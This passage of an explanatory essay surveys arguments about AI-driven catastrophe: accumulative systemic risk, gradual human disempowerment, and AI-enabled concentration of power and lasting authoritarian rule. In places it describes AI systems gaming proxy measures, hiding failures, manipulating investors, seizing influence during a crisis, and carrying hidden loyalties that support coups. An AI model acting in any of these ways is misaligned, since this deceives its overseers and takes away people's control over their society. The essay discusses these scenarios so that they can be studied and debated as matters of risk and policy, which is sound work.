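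Connections can make each society less likely to collapse, but they may also let one collapse spread to others. Trade, for example, helps a country through a bad harvest but can also spread a worldwide shortage. Interconnection alone therefore doesn't settle whether societies are becoming more fragile.

The claim about falling resilience has a similar gap, because AI can also help societies cope. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives examples such as detecting cyberattacks, speeding up research on medical countermeasures and repairing old, insecure computer code. It adds that building resilience in one area can strengthen others, which is the reverse of the process in MISTER. *Understanding Polycrisis* reports the related criticism that crises often lead to innovation and cooperation. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička criticizes Kasirzadeh for including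 only feedback that makes the risks worse. For the hypothesis to hold, the damage must outpace these gains in resilience, and nobody has measured whether it does.

The claim that the collapse would be permanent has the least support. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. That connectedness explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would last. The pandemic disrupted economies everywhere, but they recovered.

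Research on global catastrophes offers a better argument that a collapse could be permanent. Survivors might be unable to rebuild an industrial economy because earlier generations had burned most of the easily reached fossil fuels and forgotten simpler ways of making things. This is a serious possibility but necessarily speculative. If the collapse were not permanent, the hypothesis would describe a global catastrophic risk rather than an existential one. Kasirzadeh also allows this weaker reading.

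### Social harm as a vulnerability

A more modest version of the argument does not depend on a critical threshold or a permanent collapse. Researchers who study global catastrophic risk often distinguish a hazard, such as a virus or a war, from a society's vulnerability to it. Weak institutions are a vulnerability because they can make almost any hazard deadlier.

Suppose a new virus would kill 600,000 people in a country where most people follow medical advice. After years of AI-generated health rumours, the same virus would kill 1.2 million. The rumours might cause very few deaths without the virus, but they would double its death toll and move the outcome from "severe" to "catastrophic" on the scale that Saeri and colleagues used. So even someone who counts only deaths has a reason to care about damage to the information ecosystem, meaning the people, institutions and technologies through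 which a society produces and checks information.

This reasoning makes it harder to list pandemics and disinformation as separate risks. Attributing all 1.2 million deaths to the virus makes disinformation look harmless, but if an analyst also attributes 600,000 of them to disinformation and adds the two risks together, those deaths are counted twice. The example also doesn't establish the size of the effect, which would depend on how much AI had reduced trust and how many people had ignored medical advice as a result.

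Work on "polycrisis" extends the idea to several emergencies at once. *Understanding Polycrisis* reports that the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, defines a global polycrisis as "the causal entanglement of crises in multiple global systems". The institute's researchers distinguish slow stresses from the sudden events that set off a crisis, and *Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025) focuses on the stresses. The 2008 financial crisis involved both. Banks had spent years building up risky investments tied to overpriced housing, and the failure of Lehman Brothers then set off a chain of defaults. Central banks stopped the chain by rescuing other banks and cutting interest rates, so the case supports the first part of Kasirzadeh's sequence better than its ending.

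As researchers define it, a polycrisis does not have to kill hundreds of millions of people or do permanent damage. Their work supports the claim that social harms can worsen other disasters, but it doesn't show that AI is pushing civilization towards collapse.

### What would count against the hypothesis

Other writers have adopted the distinction more than they have tested it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists mass unemployment and the erosion of knowledge among "accumulative systemic risks". *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that declining shared prosperity is likely to have cascading effects that end in catastrophe. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea to everyday conversations with chatbots, but calls its scenario illustrative and "not evidence" that every system would develop this way.

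This view is hard to test because Kasirzadeh does not say where the critical threshold lies. She suggests that setting one would require historical trends, expert judgement and constant monitoring, and leaves the task to future work. Almost no observation could refute the claim that such a collapse is possible. If none has happened by 2040, a supporter can say that society has not yet reached the threshold. A country's strong recovery from a shock would also be consistent with the zigzag line.

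The claim that AI is already reducing resilience is easier to test. If it is true, societies that rely more on AI should take longer to recover from similar shocks, and trouble in one sector should spread further into others. Researchers could compare how quickly regions restore hospital services after a cyberattack, or how many people follow official advice during a flood. Recovery times that stayed the same or fell over ten years of heavy AI use would count against the claim. Longer recovery times would support it only if researchers had ruled out other causes, such as ageing power lines or budget cuts.

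Kasirzadeh proposes computer simulations as a next step. The simulations could show which combinations of feedback lead to collapse, but they would need the same measurements. A simulation with invented values for the strength of each link would mostly reproduce its designer's assumptions.

Even good recovery times could mislead. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh models accumulative risk, which she calls "aggregative", on financial crises. Before 2008, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another. The system kept absorbing small shocks until it was close to failure. Regulators now use stress tests to estimate whether a bank could survive a sudden loss, and Vredenburgh suggests developing similar tests for social systems. But no figure comparable to a bank's reserves exists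 for a society's trust or its ability to govern itself.

### Vredenburgh's challenge and the reply

Vredenburgh was responding to an article by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who estimated humanity's chances by listing four ways it might survive AI. Technical limits might prevent very powerful systems, society might ban their development, the systems might share human goals, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous ones. Vredenburgh objected that technical limits would not protect a society that had already made itself fragile by using weaker AI everywhere. She also doubted that an accident would prompt a ban in time, because a society that absorbs shocks until it nears a tipping point gives little warning.

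In their published reply, Cappelen and colleagues said their model could include slow risks because it covers a very long period. If fairly weak AI caused extinction over several centuries, they would not count its limits as a "technical plateau" that had saved humanity. This keeps the model consistent, but it also means nobody could tell that AI had reached a safe plateau just by observing that its abilities had stopped growing.

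The two sides also disagreed about the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that decision-makers should avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh argued that what the principle recommends depends on whether decisions are judged one at a time or together. Suppose a regulator forbids any AI product with more than a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and companies release 1,000 products that each carry an independent chance of 0.01 percent. Each product is well under the limit, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 9.5 percent. If the risk is accumulative, the products could also make one another more dangerous, so the real chance might be higher.

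Cappelen and colleagues accepted the point as a description of politics but not as a flaw in the principle. They replied that each year of development makes further development more likely, because society comes to depend on AI, and that a careful regulator should include that effect in this year's decision. They added that the total risk will at some point pass the permitted level, and the principle then requires a ban. They conceded that it may be hard in practice to tell when that has happened. A regulator following their advice would need an estimate of the total risk, including the interactions between products, and Kasirzadeh's hypothesis does not yet provide one.

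## The view that people gradually lose influence over society

People could permanently lose control of their society without a collapse, even while the economy was booming. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, describes how this might happen. Companies, governments and audiences would replace human work with AI because the AI was cheaper or better. Each replacement would slightly reduce people's influence over the economy, politics and culture, until they could not regain it. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or anyone planning the result.

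### Why institutions serve people now

The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and these systems have needed people to function. Factories need healthy workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs need singers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems have kept serving human interests only because of this need, and that once AI removes it, companies and governments can keep growing whether or not people do well.

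The paper does not claim that today's institutions are just. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, argues in its own profile, also called *Gradual Disempowerment*, that institutions are roughly aligned with human interests. As evidence, it cites that humanity has become larger, richer and longer-lived, though it calls wars and pollution obvious exceptions.

Some readers doubt even this modest starting point. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a 2026 forum essay, cites a study of 1,779 US policy issues between 1981 and 2002, in which the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organized interests, the citizens generally lost. The essay concludes that institutions were already failing before AI, so people may hand over control faster than the paper assumes. The finding could also weaken the paper's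 premise. If ordinary Americans had little say over policy in those years and still became richer and lived longer, their welfare depended less on their influence than the paper assumes.

History also shows that the powerful can depend completely on people without serving their interests, as plantation owners did with enslaved workers. Workers benefit from being needed when they can refuse to work, leave or vote. The premise is therefore more convincing as a claim about bargaining power. AI would reduce that power because a refusal to work would no longer harm the employer.

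### The economy, the state and culture without human participation

People who lose their wages also lose much of their influence over the economy as customers. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute loss. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while people's share of its income falls from 90 to 20 percent, with the rest going to automated companies that reinvest it. People are more than twice as rich as before, but their loss is relative because they now direct only a fifth of the spending. It becomes absolute if the automated companies outbid people for land and energy, so that people can no longer afford what they need.

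Economists would expect some human jobs to survive, because even a worker who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. Duvenaud responds that people may be too slow and unreliable to be worth including in production that runs at machine speed. Competition may be milder at first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone.

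A state depends on its citizens for taxes, staff and soldiers. A government that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has less reason to give its citizens a voice. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) illustrates this worry with states that live on oil. A government with automated police also doesn't have to fear that its officers will refuse to fire on a crowd. Citizens could lose influence in these ways even if elections continue. In Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), citizens still vote and their representatives still meet, but the representatives approve recommendations that no human can understand. Sahoo expects the change to take about thirty years.

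Culture is the least obvious of the three. Until now, people have had to create, choose and pass on every idea, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a forum response from August 2025, calls it one of the paper's best points that cultures have had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. A belief that people should leave every decision to machines would once have weakened the community that adopted it. If machines did the work, the belief could spread while the community's economy thrived.

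### One loop through all three

Kulveit and colleagues argue that losing influence in one area causes people to lose it in the others. Suppose a country requires a trained person to review every loan decision. Its banks pay 100,000 reviewers $60,000 each, or $6 billion a year in total, and already use AI for most of their other work. The banks want the rule repealed, so they spend $100 million of their AI profits on lobbying, political donations and sponsored articles about faster loans. The reviewers' union collects 1 percent of wages, or $60 million a year, which has to cover both its opposition to the repeal and everything else it does.

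The banks win a partial exemption and dismiss half of the reviewers. They now save $3 billion a year, while the union's income has fallen to $30 million. When the banks ask for a full exemption, they have more to spend and a weaker opponent. The treasury collects less tax from reviewers and more from bank profits, which gives the finance minister a new reason to agree. The public is also friendlier to the second campaign, because fewer voters know anyone who does the job or remember why the rule existed.

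The paper's comparison is with the tobacco industry, which used its profits to influence politics and culture. That history only partly supports the argument. Tobacco companies delayed regulation for decades, but governments eventually taxed and restricted smoking, and in many countries far fewer people now smoke. A supporter of the paper could reply that those governments still needed healthy workers and had to pay for the sick ones. Jedlička criticizes both the paper and Kasirzadeh's hypothesis for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. In the loan example, a public backlash after the first dismissals could stop the loop.

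Later writers disagree about where the process would begin. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the entry point, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. In its account, a distorted culture leads to bad politics, then to weak regulation, and then to faster adoption of AI. The loan example starts with profits instead. If both routes are possible, a government that protected jobs but ignored the media, or the reverse, would leave one open.

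### Christiano's "whimper"

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a similar future in *What failure looks like* (2019), which argues that trial and error works best on goals that can be measured quickly. For example, it is easier to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. Machine learning, which improves a system by testing huge numbers of small changes, would make easily measured goals much easier to achieve but help less with the others.

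People would therefore give AI systems goals that stand in for what they really want, and these goals would gradually stop matching it. For example, police forces would reduce complaints and raise the public's sense of security, at first by preventing crime and later by hiding failures and discouraging people from complaining. For a while, officials could notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system would become too complicated for them, and they would need AI to choose the measures as well. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

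The second half of Christiano's post describes a "bang", in which AI systems that seek influence seize it during a crisis. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on such an event. A more important difference is that Christiano described what happens if developers fail to build AI that tries to do what its operators want, while Kulveit and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that people could lose control even if developers succeed. Their argument therefore applies to more possible futures, but it is harder to defend because they have to explain why obedient machines would not help people keep control.

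### A loss that looks like success

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis ends with a shock that a weakened society cannot survive. Under gradual disempowerment, by contrast, the power grid might become more reliable every year and hospitals might recover from cyberattacks faster than ever. Measuring recovery times could reveal falling resilience, but it would not reveal this loss of influence. Christiano expects people to get richer for some time, and thinks there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

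*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives the clearest definition of the end point. Surviving humans are permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and have no realistic way to regain it. The paper scores influence from 0 to 1 but acknowledges that any score depends on which kinds of influence the assessor thinks matter. Depending on AI is not enough to meet this definition. A city that lets AI run its buses keeps control if it can change the routes, replace the supplier or hire drivers again. The scale doesn't show how influence is divided among people. If one ruler commanded obedient machines, humanity could appear to have kept control even though nearly everyone had lost it.

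The claim that people would lose influence permanently rests on how much work they would have handed over to AI. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described a scenario in which people delegate to 100 billion AI workers. People who wanted to reverse this would have nobody else to do the work, and the AI workers would be powerful enough to stop them. Only the first obstacle would remain if the AI workers were perfectly obedient. The case for permanence is therefore weaker in versions of this view where no AI seeks power, because a very difficult change is still possible.

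Such a world could meet Bostrom's definition of existential risk if it permanently destroyed most of humanity's potential, even though it would not meet any threshold based on deaths. 80,000 Hours suggests that this could happen if AI systems with no conscious experiences replaced people, or if ruthless competition between digital agents came to dominate the future. Kulveit and colleagues go further and consider extinction plausible, because giving billions of people a good life takes a substantial part of the world's resources. This is the most speculative step, since it requires AI-run institutions to compete with people for land and energy, and every law that protects people's share to fail.

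### Advisers that work for people

If AI systems do what their users want, everyone could have an adviser as clever as those working for banks and ministries. 80,000 Hours lists a similar argument as a reason not to worry, saying that advanced AI may help humanity get through the problem if humanity avoids the other dangers. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argued that "corrigible" AI, which accepts correction from its user, addresses the threat directly because it extends what the user can do. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, and one of their proposals is to develop AI "delegates" that would represent people faithfully while remaining competitive.

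Mowshowitz is much more pessimistic in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He expects people to hand over power voluntarily even if each AI is aligned with its user and developer, and he knows of no good solution. One reason is that good advice for each person can produce a bad result for all of them. An honest AI adviser would tell a factory owner to automate before competitors do, and would tell the competitors the same. It could also tell a dismissed worker how much bargaining power she has lost, but it couldn't restore that power.

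GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, argues that competition within political and cultural systems could disempower people even if they can still shut AIs down. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a company whose board overrules its AI, after which the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. The board learns not to overrule the AI again, although it still can.

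The objection still has considerable force, because capable advisers could help people coordinate as well as compete. They might negotiate an agreement among a thousand factory owners, or explain a 900-page bill to every voter it affects. Whether this would be enough depends partly on who could afford the best advisers. A bank's system might have thousands of times as much computing power as the free one on a reviewer's phone.

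### Living on capital or transfers

People without jobs could still own shares in the companies that replaced them. In an economy ten times larger, even a small holding might pay for a comfortable life. But many people own no shares, and those who do don't necessarily control anything. In Christiano's story, investors try to use their growing profits to affect the world, and their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who also argues that owning capital will not prevent disempowerment.

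Governments could support everyone else by taxing AI and paying out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people who once had some power over employers would then depend entirely on the state, at the same time as the state stopped depending on them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* therefore urges governments to pass such taxes before they lose their incentive to do so. However, the taxes would also increase the share of public revenue that comes from AI, which is expected to make governments less responsive.

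Pensioners offer some reassurance. They no longer work, yet governments in rich democracies pay them large sums and find it politically difficult to stop. But pensioners vote alongside working people who expect to retire and want the system to last. If hardly anyone worked, people could still vote, but they could not strike and would have little tax revenue to withhold. The example suggests that transfers could last as long as elections remained effective, so this objection holds only if the argument is wrong that people would lose political influence.

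### Whether losing influence would be bad

Influence and welfare differ, and a person might happily give up some influence for more welfare. 80,000 Hours accepts that some forms of disempowerment could look like a utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent AI systems. Humanity might also decide to leave the future to AI systems it regards as worthy descendants. Some people go further and argue that a peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view.

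There are two replies, and they appeal to different people. The first is a safety argument that people who control nothing can't correct a mistake, so their welfare depends on the AI systems remaining benevolent for as long as humanity exists. The second is that governing oneself matters even when somebody else would do it better. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) reports a warning of this kind, about people who are materially protected but have no political agency.

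Someone who cares only about welfare can accept the first reply and reject the second. They would see gradual disempowerment as a catastrophe only to the extent that it makes a bad future more likely, and a trustworthy guarantee of good treatment would remove most of their concern. Someone who values self-government would see it as a serious loss even if people lived comfortably, though perhaps not one that destroys most of the future's value. 80,000 Hours puts most weight on whether people choose the outcome, and worries about an accidental handover that few people would endorse.

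### How strong is the competition?

The argument also holds only if people who use AI outcompete those who refuse to. Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist the pressure to use AI "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". Christiano similarly expects any country that slows down to fall behind economically and militarily.

Those who fall behind economically can still survive. If two equal economies grew at 2 and 10 percent a year, the faster one would be about 4.5 times as large after 20 years. Canada has long existed beside the United States, whose economy is more than ten times the size of its own. Within countries, laws that apply to every firm can also protect a human role from competition, as the loan-review rule did until the banks changed it. Competition is probably strongest among companies with thin profit margins and armies that expect to fight each other, and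 weaker in courts, schools and local government.

Weaker competition would slow the process but might not stop it, since managers may want to automate even when no rival forces them to. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) describes one way this could become hard to reverse. He thinks that AI agents are currently too unreliable for a sudden takeover, but that most ways of making them reliable involve rebuilding human work around them. Waymo's driverless taxis, for instance, began in an area of suburban Phoenix with sunny weather and new roads on a grid. If an office rewrote all its procedures to suit an AI agent, its staff might later be unable to take the work back, even if the office had no competitors.

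### How the idea fared in 2026

Eisenpress (2024) asked in *Gradual AI Disempowerment* whether an AI takeover could happen gradually, before the paper by Kulveit and colleagues made the idea well known. A version of that paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), later appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, which gave the argument a place in mainstream AI research.

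The view reached a general audience in October 2026 with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026). The feature, by Shaun Raviv, reports that researchers want preparations to begin now and that one of them calls it "a civilization-scale problem". A month earlier, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted that some people now use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean humanity's loss of control over society. Estimates of the probability of doom may therefore refer to quite different outcomes. Duvenaud has put the probability at 70 to 80 percent by 2100, but his figure covers the destruction of much of what humanity values by any route, not just gradual disempowerment.

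The paper gives no probability or timetable, as EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) pointed out. 80,000 Hours says the likelihood of the various scenarios is very uncertain. Most later papers extend the argument to new areas, such as tax policy or culture, without testing it. Workplace evidence is still thin. An April 2026 MIT report on more than 20 companies, as described by EconoTimes, found workers spending more of their time supervising automated systems. That could be an early stage of losing control or an ordinary change in how people exercise it.

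Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output and cultural content, and its role in company decisions, policy and law, but do not say what level should cause alarm. These figures would show how much people had delegated to AI, which is easier to measure than whether they could take it back. A more direct test would be to follow companies and public agencies that try to withdraw an AI system, and record how many succeed, how long it takes and what it costs. If withdrawal became steadily slower and more expensive across many sectors, even where the AI worked as intended, that would be evidence for the paper's central claim.

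## The view that the main danger is concentrated power and lasting authoritarian rule

Some researchers think the main danger comes from the people who control AI, because an owner could use even perfectly obedient AI against everyone else. A president, a general, a ruling party or the executives of an AI company could use it to take power, or to keep power they already had, and never have to give it up. AI becomes more useful for this as it follows instructions more reliably. Unlike gradual disempowerment, which can happen without anyone intending it, a seizure of power requires someone who wants it, but it doesn't require AI with goals of its own.

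### Why rulers have needed other people

Dictators need soldiers to control the streets, officials to collect taxes and engineers to run power stations, and any of these people can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to take over in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Rulers also avoid giving some orders because they fear refusal.

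Surveillance has also depended on people. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which employed around 90,000 people and used about 190,000 informants to watch a population of 16 million. That was roughly one watcher for every 60 inhabitants. At the same ratio, a country of 1.4 billion would need more than 23 million watchers. Page worries that a government could instead assign an AI agent to every citizen to read their messages and report early signs of disloyalty.

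Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this reasoning to sudden takeovers in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) and identify three broad dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that others believe are neutral. A small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and gain an unmatched advantage in strategy, weapons or hacking. In each case, the people seizing power would need far fewer human accomplices, which would lower their risk of exposure.

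AI would reduce a ruler's reliance on other people only as far as it can replace their labour, and coercion is partly physical. Facial recognition can identify a protester, but at present a police officer has to make the arrest. Data centres need electricians, and chips that often come from abroad. But a ruler would not have to replace everyone. If automated forces let 10,000 guards hold a capital that once required 200,000 soldiers, the ruler could pick the 10,000 most loyal.

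Developers could also train AI to refuse unlawful orders, as some soldiers do. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against AI assistance with coups, audits for hidden loyalties and shared access to the strongest systems. These measures would make the check on rulers depend on the companies and agencies that train the models instead of on soldiers. A few people there could remove that check much faster than anyone could retrain an entire army.

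The number of organizations involved is already small. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. The panel warns that concentration in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture". Its figures don't show whether anyone intends to use computing power this way, and the American share belongs to several competing companies.

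### Why such a regime might last

The death of a dictator often changes the regime. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, for example, his successors abandoned much of his programme within a few years. The economist Bryan Caplan made succession central to *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 book. In extracts on Econlib (2005), he argues that "succession is the key to longevity". A totalitarian state needs heirs who still believe in it, but as long as freer countries exist, it must expose potential heirs to those countries' influence or fall dangerously behind. Caplan concludes that the great dangers are any technology that helps to solve the succession problem and any movement towards world government.

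Caplan guessed that there was a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more, according to Econlib (2008). This is one economist's judgement, he acknowledged the guesswork in it, and it long predates today's AI systems.

Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman have since argued, in work on lock-in, that advanced AI could let a regime preserve its goals without relying on human heirs. The regime could store a description of its goals in many digital copies, compare the copies and repair any that had changed. AI systems with those goals could run the police and the army, and check that each new generation of AI systems shared them. If no outside power could overthrow it, such a regime might pursue the same goals for millions of years.

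This argument concerns what would be technically possible, and it assumes that developers can give AI exactly the goals somebody intends, which nobody can yet do reliably. The ruler would also have to decide whether the machines' instructions can be changed. If whoever holds office can change them, the next leader can change course, and the succession problem returns. If nobody can change them, the founder can't correct a mistake either. A cautious dictator might prefer to keep the instructions changeable, and the regime would then be much less permanent.

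Surveillance and control of information could protect a regime while it solved this problem. Opponents have to find one another before they can organize, and a government that reads private messages can stop them early. According to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, a study of six AI systems calls this "anticipatory repression". The study also describes "symbolic safeguards", meaning oversight that continues on paper but has no real enforcement power. A country could therefore keep its courts and complaints offices long after they stopped restraining anyone.

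### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI already helps an authoritarian government comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news-based records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost 3 million government contracts. It identified 7,837 Chinese firms that made facial-recognition AI, and about 28,000 contracts between such firms and police or other security agencies.

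They first found that unrest led local governments to buy more of the technology, mostly in the following quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely values typically vary), purchases later rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small, early sign of AI replacing the people a government depends on, although it also shows that the police still needed staff to use the AI's results.

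It was harder to find out whether the purchases reduced unrest. Places with more unrest buy more police AI, so a simple comparison could make surveillance look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather but is outside officials' control. They estimated how much unrest the local weather would normally produce on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. Then they checked whether the same weather produced less unrest in places that had already bought more police AI.

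A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of police AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, so a stormless spell that would normally have added eight incidents would have added about six. Where the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools. That last result makes it less likely that the findings merely reflect well-run local governments buying more technology and also having fewer protests.

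Some other difference between the places could still explain part of the effect, because the purchases, unlike the weather, were not a matter of chance. Two of the four versions of the main estimate are statistically significant only at the weak 10 percent level. Most importantly, the study measures local incidents, many of which posed no threat to the Communist Party's rule. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

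Their other main finding is that firms that won a security contract after local unrest had produced about 49 percent more software two years later, including products for ordinary commercial customers, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Caplan expected closed regimes to fall behind their rivals, but the competitive pressure on them is weaker if spending on repression also speeds up innovation. In a mathematical model by Gomes (2026), harsh autocracy and fast AI progress can coexist as long as surveillance works well. When it works badly, harsher rule goes with declining technology and lower output.

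### False alarms and bad information

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, doubt that AI can identify a regime's opponents well enough, because real opponents are rare. In their example, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are genuine threats. It would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police could ignore the alerts, which would make the system useless, or pursue them and anger thousands of loyal citizens. Raising the threshold for an alert would reduce false alarms but miss more real opponents.

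They think better data would not solve this, because people use coded language or leave their phones at home once they know what the system flags. Local officials also distort the figures, hiding trouble when their superiors want stability and exaggerating it when they want vigilance. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the COVID-19 health codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest. Later that year, demonstrations against lockdowns spread to several cities, and the government abruptly relaxed its rules.

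Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach", but a regime can last for a long time without being perfect. Their numbers also depend on the accuracy they assume. At 99.99 percent, the same scan would flag about 100 innocent people, few enough for officers to investigate individually. Nobody knows whether a scan could detect something as changeable as disloyalty that accurately. A more serious problem is that false alarms hurt a ruler mainly by making people less willing to cooperate, so a ruler who no longer needed their cooperation could arrest 10,000 innocent people with little harm to his rule.

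Iran illustrates both sides of the dispute. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that AI-driven street cameras failed to make women obey the dress code and did not prevent the huge protests of January 2026. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. It still needed gunmen who would fire on a crowd, but automated forces might one day replace them.

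The overall number of protests in China supports the same conclusion as the Iranian case. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, cite the China Dissent Monitor, which has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent even as digital control has grown. This rise is compatible with the results on facial recognition, since protests might have risen faster without the technology, but it counts against the idea that surveillance has already made the Chinese government secure.

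Carrozza and colleagues see more danger in countries that are still becoming authoritarian. China built its system over decades, on top of a dense network of neighbourhood committees and local police. Other governments can now buy much of the technology as a package, and a later government may find it hard to remove. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a study that found 11 African governments had together spent more than $2 billion on AI-powered surveillance. This spending is evidence of demand for the technology, but it doesn't measure how well the technology works.

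Democracies use these tools as well. Indian police scanned crowds with facial recognition during recent youth protests over leaked exam papers, according to HRF's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter*, and activists have challenged the practice in court. Whether the police obey an unfavourable ruling will matter more than which software they own. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) likewise describes AI as making authoritarian practices cheaper and harder to trace under any kind of government, rather than creating them.

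### Rival states and better-informed citizens

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says that a regime that wanted to rule permanently would first need to dominate a large part of the world, and then eliminate foreign competition, resistance at home and social change. No totalitarian state has come close to doing this. 80,000 Hours thinks that most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would eventually end, but only after causing immense suffering.

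Rival states are better at stopping a regime from spreading than at bringing it down. North Korea's regime has survived since 1948 beside a much richer and freer neighbour, and has passed power through three generations of one family. Many other countries have returned to democracy after authoritarian rule, but those authoritarian rulers still depended on human soldiers and officials. A large military lead from AI could also leave rivals unable to stop a regime from spreading, which is why Davidson and colleagues worry about exclusive access to the strongest systems.

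Caplan's argument implies that some ways of preventing other catastrophes could increase the risk of lasting authoritarian rule. A world authority with the power to inspect every data centre might stop the development of dangerous AI, but if it became oppressive, there would be no free countries outside its reach. An agreement among separate states that monitor one another carries less of this risk, though it may be easier to break.

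AI might also help citizens restrain their rulers. Page describes an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which people who used AI to investigate political questions became better at telling true claims from false ones. An ordinary internet search produced about the same gains, so the experiment gives little reason to expect a large shift in power. A more practical example is Rosie, a program that Brazilian activists launched in 2016 to find suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. Page adds that these benefits require AI that serves each user's interests. Even with such AI, citizens who learn that an official is corrupt need a means of acting on it, such as a vote, a court or a strike.

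### A catastrophe with few deaths

According to *The totalitarian threat*, the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century killed more than 100 million civilians but needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power. They used most of the violence to force people to live differently. A future regime with easier ways to find and discourage opponents might kill far fewer people. *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) quotes a prediction that autocracies "may end up looking less violent" because they can prevent unrest before it starts.

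A bloodless takeover would fall outside California's SB 53, and a coup that killed 500 people probably would too if human commanders directed the AI throughout. The law could apply if a model with a hidden loyalty evaded its developer's control and more than 50 people died or suffered serious injuries in one incident. Even then, it would cover the deaths during the coup but not the harm from decades of dictatorship afterward.

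Ord's definition gives the opposite result because it includes the future that people lose. If a world regime lasted a thousand years, with a stable population of 8 billion and an average lifespan of 80 years, about 100 billion people would be born under it. None of them could choose another government, even if the regime killed few of them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* similarly classes AI-enabled control over hundreds of millions of people as catastrophic if society can eventually recover, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential.

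Ord's unrecoverable dystopia is a world with little or no value, so permanence alone does not make a regime one. A regime that kept people in fear and poverty forever would clearly qualify. Whether a permanent dictatorship whose people lived comfortably would qualify depends, as with gradual disempowerment, on how much of the future's value lies in self-government.

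## The view that these harms are serious but "catastrophe" is the wrong word

Two groups of critics take AI's social harms seriously but object to calling them catastrophic. One group expects societies to manage the harms, as they managed the damage from earlier technologies. The other thinks the harms are already grave, and that definitions based on mass death or the fate of all humanity make it easy to overlook the people who suffer them.

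### AI as a normal technology

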